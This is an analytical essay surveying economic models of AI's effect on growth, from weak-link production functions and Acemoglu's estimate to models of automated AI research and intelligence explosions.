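In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1 in private business and becomes negative in software. The results also depend on σ. The growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 is at least 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5. A loss above 100% means productivity would have fallen.

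### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year, and run the model with two rates of machine improvement.

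The simulation that continues past trends uses the 3.6-point gap between machines and people. Growth speeds up, but in the March 2026 draft it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with steady growth. Jones and Tonetti also try versions in which machines eventually do everything, in which 3% of tasks stay human forever, and in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three versions are almost indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so whether AI can ever do the last few tasks would matter little in practice this century.

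The faster simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. As in the data-driven model, infinite income isn't realistic, but growth would be extraordinary well before then. If 3% of tasks stay human forever, income remains finite and growth eventually falls back to 0.5%, the rate at which people improve.

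This simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the long-run American rate, so the 2060 result is better read as "about 40 years after machines everywhere begin improving like computers" than as a calendar date. The model can't be used to determine whether machines have begun improving this way.

The results have also changed between drafts. In the January draft, the gain in income by 2060 under past trends was 19%, and the minimum gap between machine and human improvement across the industries studied was 5 points, compared with 3 in the March draft. Jones's slides from May show growth of 13% by 2040 in the faster simulation, up from nearly 10%. The finding that growth accelerates slowly under past trends has not changed, so it is probably safer to rely on than any particular percentage.

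### Infinite software

Jones often illustrates weak links by asking what would happen if software became infinitely productive. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and he answers that GDP would rise by only about 2%.

The calculation uses the ceiling for workers who do not move to other tasks, but measures the automated tasks by their share of costs, s, because tasks are hard to count. Output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). With s at 2% and σ at 0.5, the gain is about 2%. It is less than 1% at σ = 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer for their other results, and about 6% at σ = 0.75.

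The history of computing gives this result some support. As Jones points out, a desktop computer today has about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

But the result covers only tasks that software already does, not work people do now that AI could automate by writing new software. Someone who expects AI coding tools to matter because they will help to automate accounting, logistics and research can accept the 2% figure without changing their mind.

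Jones and Tonetti also run the calculation for cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour and about a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in cognitive work raises GDP by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5, and it raises GDP to 3.4 times its old level at σ = 0.75. These figures again assume that displaced workers don't move to the remaining human tasks. If they did, doubling the labour available for those tasks, and were as good at them as the existing workers, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%. Many would not be as good, at least for some years, so under these assumptions the gain would probably fall between the two figures.

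### Work that growth can do without

Jones and Tonetti's production function makes every task essential. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, drops that assumption in *We Won't be Missed* and asks which work is essential to growth. He assumes that AGI already exists and defines it as AI that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. Each kind of work has its own α, the amount of computing power that replaces one unit of human work. The total amount done is the human work plus Q/α, where Q is the computing power used.

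Restrepo then distinguishes "bottleneck" from "supplementary" work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the economy does ever more of it or each extra hour of it becomes ever more valuable. Producing energy is a plausible example. Supplementary work has value, but growth doesn't depend on it. Live theatre might be supplementary, since an economy could keep growing with the same number of actors.

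As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and economic growth then follows the growth of computing power. Some supplementary work may stay human permanently, and Restrepo suggests this could apply to much of the work people do today (Fortune, 2026). Wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If $5 of computation can replace an hour of someone's labour, the wage for that hour approaches $5. People still earn something, but their share of a rapidly growing economy falls towards zero.

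Restrepo's concept of bottleneck work is close to a formal definition of key tasks. If AI could do all bottleneck work, growth could continue without limit, even if people still did many other things that AI did badly, such as theatre. But Restrepo gets this result by assuming that machines can do every kind of work at some finite cost, so his model can't be used to determine whether an AI without human-like learning could do all the bottleneck work.

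*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) replies that some physical tasks may be bottlenecks that machines can't take over. If computing power grows without limit, a single essential task that is infinitely costly to automate is enough to keep people necessary. If computing power stays finite, an essential task that is very costly to automate can also keep them necessary. The paper assumes that such tasks exist and doesn't identify them by measurement, so it disagrees with Restrepo about what machines will be able to do.

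### How easily tasks replace one another

The ceilings are very sensitive to σ, and Jones and Tonetti's choice of 0.3 is at the low end. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that other models of AI-driven growth use values from 0.5 to 0.67. Its own baseline is 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Automating 90% of tasks gives a ceiling of 27 times when σ is 0.3 and about 370 times when it is 0.61.

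A higher value of σ can also make growth eventually explode. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of how strongly automation and research reinforce each other. Growth explodes if the measure is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. The measure is 0.95 under past trends and 2.06 if machines everywhere improve like computers. It is roughly (0.5% + x/(1−σ))/3%, where x is the yearly rate of automation. With x at 1.7%, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the result from about 0.98 to 1.3. A modest change in σ, which nobody knows precisely, is therefore enough to turn eventual steady growth into an eventual explosion.

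One reason to expect a higher σ in the long run is that families change what they buy and firms redesign their products, which takes more than a year or two after a price change. Jones and Tonetti already allow for part of this. Most studies they cite put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7. They treat those estimates as an upper limit on σ, because firms can also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

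Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. If σ were above 1, I would expect the share to grow. Twenty-five years is fairly long, so I consider this decent evidence that computing and other tasks are complements. But it covers only one input and can't distinguish a σ of 0.3 from one of 0.6.

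### Reorganising production around cheap machines

The models assume a fixed list of tasks, but firms can also change which tasks they need done. Digital cameras, for example, made developing film unnecessary without automating it. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing an old task, such as tilling soil by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a GPS-guided tractor. Dropping a task is harder to fit into a model where every task is essential. If firms can often drop tasks, weak links will hold back growth less than the formula implies.

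Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that a firm's gain from AI depends on where the automatable steps of a job fall as well as on how many there are. If AI can do five of a job's ten steps and those five are consecutive, a person can hand over the work once and take it back at the end, but if they alternate with human steps, the work changes hands repeatedly. Current AI use fits this account, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. A firm that can reorder its steps may therefore get much more from the same AI.

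Reorganisation takes time. The *'tech economics' directory*, an online collection of notes, attributes slow productivity growth partly to company processes that assume human workers throughout and need rethinking before automation pays. So reorganisation raises the long-run ceiling, but the economy won't necessarily reach it sooner.

Inventors can also aim at the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the January draft for using a single stock of ideas that improves productivity across all tasks. In practice, improving a task that holds back the whole economy would be extremely profitable. Farboodi and colleagues' model of data-driven automation has a similar mechanism, in which scarce tasks attract more work and so produce more of the data that machines learn from. Directed research should shorten the delay that Jones and Tonetti find,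 but money doesn't guarantee a solution. Self-driving cars were well funded, yet Jones notes that they have taken more than 20 years since the 2005 race held by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

### Whether AI will break with past automation

Coey also complains more broadly that a growth economist would have recognised the model's basic parts ten years ago. Its numbers come from decades when machines couldn't write programs or read scientific papers. AI may change the parameters that govern research by making it easier to combine old ideas or to choose which experiments to run. The model also has one general stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that improves AI itself. Models that treat AI research separately can behave very differently. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks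 don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the production function as a third input beside people and machines. Their number could grow with investment, unlike the human population. They would relieve the shortage of labour in tasks they can do, but no number of them would relieve it in tasks that stay human because AI lacks a required ability.

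Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives the highest forecast among these critics, with growth of 30% or more by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, which uses σ = 0.2. Most of the difference comes from robots. Bayesian Investor expects machines to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and argues that σ matters little after that because the remaining weak links, such as energy, will mostly not be human labour.

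Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work may stay human for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The historical data can't rule this out, because the industry figures end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress. But Bayesian Investor's evidence is mainly that AI can complete increasingly long tasks on a computer, together with early results in robot dexterity. Caring for a dementia patient overnight is far beyond what that evidence shows AI can do.

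Bayesian Investor's forecast also depends on AI being general. Bayesian Investor expects a break with the past because AI systems can apply what they learn from one task to another, an ability the forecast dates to about a decade ago. Without that ability, developers would have to automate the remaining physical jobs one by one, and the slower historical rate would be a more natural guide.

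## Estimates of what automating part of work would add

Published estimates of how much AI will add to the economy range from less than 1% to more than tenfold. The low estimates are mostly forecasts of how firms will use AI over the next ten years, while the highest assume that AI could do a whole class of work and that firms used it on an enormous scale.

### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives the best-known low estimate, based on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, the economy's productivity gain from a small change equals the percentage cost saving on the affected tasks multiplied by their share of GDP. If tasks worth 1% of GDP become 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.1%.

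MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists the four numbers that Acemoglu multiplies:

1. Tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of GDP.
2. Using AI is profitable for 23% of those tasks.
3. Where firms use it, AI cuts labour costs by 27%.
4. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of the exposed tasks.

AI therefore affects 4.6% of the economy (20% × 23%) and makes that part 14.4% cheaper (27% × 53.5%). Productivity rises by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

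Acemoglu has kept to this view. He now expects a productivity gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He thinks most studies overstate AI's benefits because they test easy, well-defined tasks. But in *Not All Is Well with AI* (Acemoglu, 2026), his slides for a World Bank talk, he wrote that agents have probably pushed the cost saving above 14.4%. If the saving doubled and nothing else changed, the ten-year gain would be only 1.3%.

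### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024) use Acemoglu's formula in *AI and Growth* and get a gain about ten times as large. The last column below shows the result of starting from Acemoglu's 0.66% and changing one input at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
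| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 6.8% |

The share of work exposed to AI affects these estimates most. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up considerably, while the 60% comes from a study of the abilities each job requires.

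The profitable share also makes a large difference. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel object, fairly, that using it for a ten-year forecast assumes AI will get no cheaper. Their 50% assumes that computing costs fall by 22% a year. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual growth, depending on the inputs used. They also calculate that AI would add 1.3 points a year if it matched the boost from electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched the American digital boom around 2000.

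None of these gains would be transformative, but the formula could hardly produce a transformative gain with any inputs. If AI were profitable for every task in the economy, Acemoglu's cost saving would give a gain of 14.4%. If labour became free everywhere, the formula would give a gain of 53.5%, while the production function used in growth models would give unlimited output. The formula is based on Hulten's theorem, which is accurate only for small changes. Acemoglu's calculation is therefore good evidence that modest savings on a few tasks won't transform the economy, but it can't show how much AI would add if it could do most tasks.

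Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", because current models can't read a room or connect distant ideas. This puts him among those who think automating key tasks isn't enough, though he bases that view on his judgement of what AI can do rather than on the formula.

### Scenarios for cognitive work

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, uses a fuller model in which AI automates only cognitive work. It gives no probabilities for its three scenarios.

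| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 without rapid advances in robotics. Faster research contributes very little to this growth because physical tasks still slow research down. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, which suggests displaced workers would be slow to move into the jobs that still need people.

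Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, along with rapid adoption. Some of the economists who reviewed the model saw the model as more of a thought experiment, while others thought it understated how much AI could speed up technological progress. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that the effect on national productivity looks small so far.

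### Automating all remote work

Matthew Barnett's 2025 estimate for Epoch AI, a research group, is far higher. Barnett supposes that AI can do all remote work, meaning anything a person could do entirely from home with a computer and internet connection. He used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and it marked about 34% as remote. Most jobs include both remote and non-remote tasks, and the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations.

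Barnett then multiplies the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000, which would take tens of billions of digital workers. He assumes that half of the displaced people move to jobs that can't be done remotely. US output roughly doubles if the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work is 0.5, and rises more than tenfold if it is 10. Barnett thinks the larger increase is more likely.

Putting other values into his production function shows how much depends on σ. These figures assume 100 times as much remote work as now:

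| σ | Output if no displaced workers move | Output if half of them move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 31 times | 31 times |

Barnett's main evidence for a high σ is the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting the production function to data that include this period gives a σ of 12.9, though he warns against trusting the exact number. He also cites research on how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones, which suggests a σ of about 4.

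The pandemic is weak evidence on whether more of one kind of work, such as accounting, could make up for less of another, such as cleaning. An accountant who takes a laptop home is still doing the same task, and the tasks that moved home were the easiest to move. Barnett acknowledges that the pandemic may only have shown that more work can be done remotely than people thought. He points out that automating remote work would then affect more of the economy, so the gains would still be large.

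Even if σ is high now, it might fall after a hundredfold increase. People can replace a trip to the cinema with a film at home, but they can't replace their meals with more films.

Barnett's production function also leaves out capital. If workers receive 60% of all income, remote tasks account for about 20% of costs rather than 34%. With σ at 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, the gain would then be about 25% instead of 50%, unless investment in buildings and machines kept pace. But remote jobs pay better than average, so their share of the economy is larger than their share of tasks. Both corrections are small compared with the effect of σ.

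### Physical work

Much of the work left to people would be physical. Moravec's paradox suggests that a lot of it will be hard to automate even though people find it easy, because seeing and moving take a great deal of computation that people don't notice.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* builds this into Restrepo's model by making physical tasks far more expensive to automate than cognitive ones. People keep an essential physical task if

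α × L > Q,

where α is the computing power needed to replace one hour of human work, L is the number of hours the task takes, and Q is the most computing power the economy will ever have.

The preprint gives an example in which replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹ computer operations, ten million times as many as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Machines can take over the physical work only after 92 years. However, the calculation appears to use an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as if it were per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, and correcting for this cuts the wait to about six years. The example also covers only about 500,000 full-time workers. For 100 million workers, the corrected wait is about 32 years.

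With the same correction, the world already has far more computing power than the cognitive task requires. AI still can't do all cognitive work, so something other than computing power must be limiting it. The same is probably true of physical work. A robot also needs capable hands and a lot of practice, and the internet doesn't record how a cup feels to hold nearly as well as it records written language.

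General-purpose robots are still far from replacing most physical workers. In 2025 Barnett thought robots able to clean an ordinary suburban house from top to bottom were years away. In September 2026, Anthropic gave bathing a patient as an example of a task that only humans can do. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030 largely because they don't model rapid advances in robotics, so their results can't be used to estimate how soon such advances might come.

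### Checking and taking responsibility

People might also have to check what AI produces. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this checking will be the main limit on growth once AI can carry out most work. They think it doesn't matter whether AI matches humans exactly, and in February 2026 they expected systems quite unlike people to transform the economy within 12 to 24 months.

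They argue that the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and on how long the consequences take to appear. More and more work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms may use AI for it anyway, because they keep the profits while other people bear much of the risk. Checkers could also become scarcer, since people learn to judge work by doing it when they are junior, and AI is taking over junior tasks.

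This limit depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. If a lawyer needs ten hours to draft a contract and one hour to check an AI's draft, AI can raise the lawyer's output at most tenfold. If another AI screens the drafts and the lawyer has to read only one in ten, the limit rises to a hundredfold.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems may miss the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of an AI's draft contracts contain a serious mistake. A checker that catches 90% of these mistakes would leave them in 0.5% of the contracts, but one that has similar training and misses 60% would leave them in 3%.

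This is a good reason not to rely on two AIs simply because they agree, but it doesn't mean a person has to check every piece of work. Some checks, such as running a program or putting a proof through a proof checker, don't depend on an AI's judgement. For other work, people can inspect a random sample to estimate how many mistakes get through.

Taking responsibility for AI's work needn't require much human time either. A car maker is liable for faults in cars that none of its managers has inspected, and insurers could cover AI's work similarly once they knew how often it failed. Failure rates are hardest to learn when failures are rare and disastrous, or take years to show, as with a new drug's long-term side effects. Human checking is therefore most likely to remain a weak link in such work.

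### Whether AI needs a body

If σ is 0.5, automating remote work would roughly double output. Over ten years, that would be growth of about 7% a year, which is unusually fast for a rich country. After that, output would grow only as fast as the amount of physical work. To keep growing at 7%, the economy would need robots, better tools or more workers to increase physical work by 7% a year.

If σ is 1, physical work is still essential, but output can keep rising without more of it. In the preprint's version of Restrepo's model, if physical and cognitive work have equal weight and computing power grows at 20% a year, the economy grows at about 10% a year with no increase in physical work.

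Lacking a body would therefore probably make a transformation smaller and slower but not prevent it, particularly since AI that can do research from a computer could help design better robots. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research brings little benefit by 2030, but they leave out some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other. However, if σ is close to 0.3 and robots improve slowly, automating all remote work would raise output by only 20 to 50%, far less than the Industrial Revolution did.

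## Models of partly automated AI research

AI research is the most commonly proposed key task. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies may well automate it before most other work, partly because it is digital and its results are often easy to measure. AI companies also have detailed data on how they do this research.

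Automating AI research also differs from automating work such as accounting, because an AI that is better at AI research can help build its own successor. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, which here means algorithms, training data and everything else apart from the chips. A company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

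In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating, even with a fixed number of chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that one would probably follow once AI could do all AI research, though their answer depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

### Research effort and the supply of ideas

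Most of these models adapt one that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it says that

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β.

A is the level of AI software, R is research effort and δ is a constant. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. β is above zero because researchers find the easy improvements first, so growth slows as A rises unless research effort keeps increasing.

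While people do the research, companies increase research effort, R, by hiring. If AI does all of it, R depends on computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Better software then increases R automatically, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and takes a year to double the total ever done. If r is 2, software efficiency quadruples, and so does the automated workforce. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but the larger workforce finishes it in six months. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold, so the next doubling takes about 17 months. The dividing line is an r of 1, at which every doubling takes a year.

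To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that running image recognition took one-eighteenth as much computing power in 2017 as in 2012. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months. If research effort had doubled every 30 months over that period, r would have been 2.

Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it separately for language models and for computer vision. Davidson and Thomas Houlden also estimated it for vision, and Ege Erdil and two co-authors estimated it for computer chess. The last column of the table below shows what each central estimate would mean if AI did all the research.

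| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Time for each doubling of research, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 46% shorter |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 16% shorter |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 13% shorter |
| Computer chess (Erdil and co-authors) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 13% longer |

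Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But three of the four ranges in the table include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

### When people still do part of the research

Eth and Davidson's analysis begins once AI can do all AI research. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, drops that assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The standard model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

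Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that are complements, as in the growth models with weak links, and defines capability as the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of computing power. Getting better at a task AI can already do counts as a gain in efficiency.

A software intelligence explosion then requires both of these to be true:

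- Efficiency returns, λη/β, are above 1.
- Capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β), are above 1.

When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running AI researchers. Capability returns measure how fast the ceiling on research (the most research possible with unlimited computing power) rises.

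Neither can make up for the other. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough computing power for AI to do the work of another 9,000. If AI can do half the tasks and σ is 0.61, the company gets the output of about 4,200 researchers. Even infinitely efficient AI would raise this to only about 5,900, because people would still have to do the other half.

Suppose AI's efficiency stays the same while it learns more tasks. Once AI can do 90% of the tasks, output reaches 10,000 researchers' worth, the most the people and chips can produce. Automating the last 10% adds nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Research output then stops growing until AI becomes more efficient.

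### The estimates and what they depend on

Tadepalli estimates both kinds of returns from recent data, then runs 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |

Both are above 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower returns in 80% of simulations.

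Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so the capability estimate relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and no longer ones. Each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work people were still doing. If people were doing 50% of the work, they would do 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and about 3% after three.

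The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had included tasks of more than one hour, the figure would have been about 30% and capability returns about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead would lower capability returns to 1.3. Either change alone leaves them above 1, but making both changes reduces them to about 0.5.

Tadepalli averages four estimates of the rate of efficiency progress, giving half the weight to a study of what it costs to run models at a fixed level of performance. That study finds that algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient each year. Used alone, this estimate would give returns of 1.36. The lowest estimate, about 9% a year, counts only improvements that help equally at every scale and would give returns of 0.1. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning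 all the other inputs together.

### Research tasks that stay human

In Tadepalli's model, the human share of research keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If it shrinks fast enough, an explosion can happen without full automation. This matters for the dispute over human-like generality, because at any moment there could still be research tasks that AI can't do.

But the model also assumes that AI eventually learns each of those tasks. If some required a kind of learning that language models never acquire, the human share would stop shrinking and the acceleration would eventually end. The ceiling on output would depend on the share of tasks left to humans. If that share were 1% and σ were 0.61, the ceiling would be about 130,000 times the output of the human researchers alone, so progress could become extraordinarily fast long before reaching it.

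With less favourable numbers, the limit could matter quite soon. If 10% of tasks stayed human and σ were 0.3, research effort could rise to at most 27 times its original level. With λ at 0.5, progress at any given level of technology would then be only about five times as fast, and rising research difficulty would gradually slow it. These figures also assume that researchers can all move to the remaining tasks and do them well. This is more plausible for a few thousand AI researchers than for a whole workforce, but someone who writes excellent code may be poor at choosing research directions.

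### Links between AI and other industries

Better software could also help produce more computing power. Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, AI might design a better chip, which lets companies run more AI researchers, who improve both software and the next chip. Higher output also pays for more chips and research, creating an economic feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

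In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about the same research, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in chip research.

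The thresholds are so low partly because this version of the model sets σ to 1, so scarce human work never becomes a bottleneck. The six-year simulation also leaves out bottlenecks. Growth can overcome them only if automation advances fast enough. Even above the threshold, output may take many decades to become infinite.

The six-year result is therefore a weak argument that automating key tasks is enough, because it assumes that AI can do all software research, which is much of what people disagree about. It is more useful as evidence that, once AI can do that research, very little automation elsewhere might be needed.

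Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration alone at roughly 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two chip loops are more likely to work but slower, because they depend on building and equipping factories.

### The strength of the feedback today

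Current AI already speeds up some research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised it by about 9%.

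The threshold comes from the effect of better algorithms on the index. Tripling training efficiency adds about seven points. If each point raised research productivity by 15%, seven points would roughly triple it, enough to keep progress at the same pace even as ideas got harder to find. At 9% per point, productivity would not quite double, and progress would slow if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

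In the model, even a feedback loop of this strength would eventually make AI progress more than twice as fast as it would be without the loop, if companies kept increasing their other inputs at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 9% figure is very rough because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that research effort has tripled each year, as software efficiency has. They note that OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than they assume, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher.

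*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when organisations share improvements, the whole field can reach self-amplifying growth even if no single organisation could do so alone.

### Experiments and parallel work

Millions of automated researchers might not help much if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work, and 10% for final training runs. Tadepalli's model leaves out these experiments. If they count as a research input, efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8 under Tadepalli's alternative figure for the growth of research effort.

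In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When they counted all research computing, the estimate was 2.58, which implies that extra researchers could compensate fairly well for scarce chips. When they counted only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, the estimate was about zero. In that case, a hundred times as many researchers with the same number of experiments would make no extra progress.

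In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips is fixed, which limits the number of large experiments, so the outcome depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some useful predictions from very small experiments, and that better methods might improve these predictions. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past.

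However, some ideas show their full value only at large scale. Tadepalli draws on a study that retrained older designs to find the sources of efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023. The study accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. Small experiments could easily have understated the value of those changes.

Adding researchers also brings diminishing returns, because they duplicate work or wait for one another's results. The estimates of r already allow for this, but they can't be used to calculate how much a sudden increase in the workforce would help, because growth data can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β. With a thousand times as many researchers, progress would be 1,000 times as fast if λ were 1, about 32 times as fast if it were 0.5, and about 8 times as fast if it were 0.3. None of these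 figures is well supported, because the historical data come from fields that grew much more gradually.

### Training time and the limits of the equations

A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and a better model can't be used until its training is finished. In the usual equations, progress is continuous, so there is no such delay and AI can become infinitely capable by a finite date. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this can't happen if each cycle of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however much each cycle achieves.

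Suppose AI capability doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on. It would become infinite within four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, capability would start doubling monthly after just under four years. It would still grow about 4,000-fold in the following year.

Ord's result therefore rules out the mathematical singularity but not very fast progress. Ord thinks growth would probably speed up as AI shortened each cycle, continue at a fast but steady rate once the cycles could get no shorter, and then level off. Even without further acceleration, AI progress ten times as fast as today's would produce a decade's worth of advances each year.

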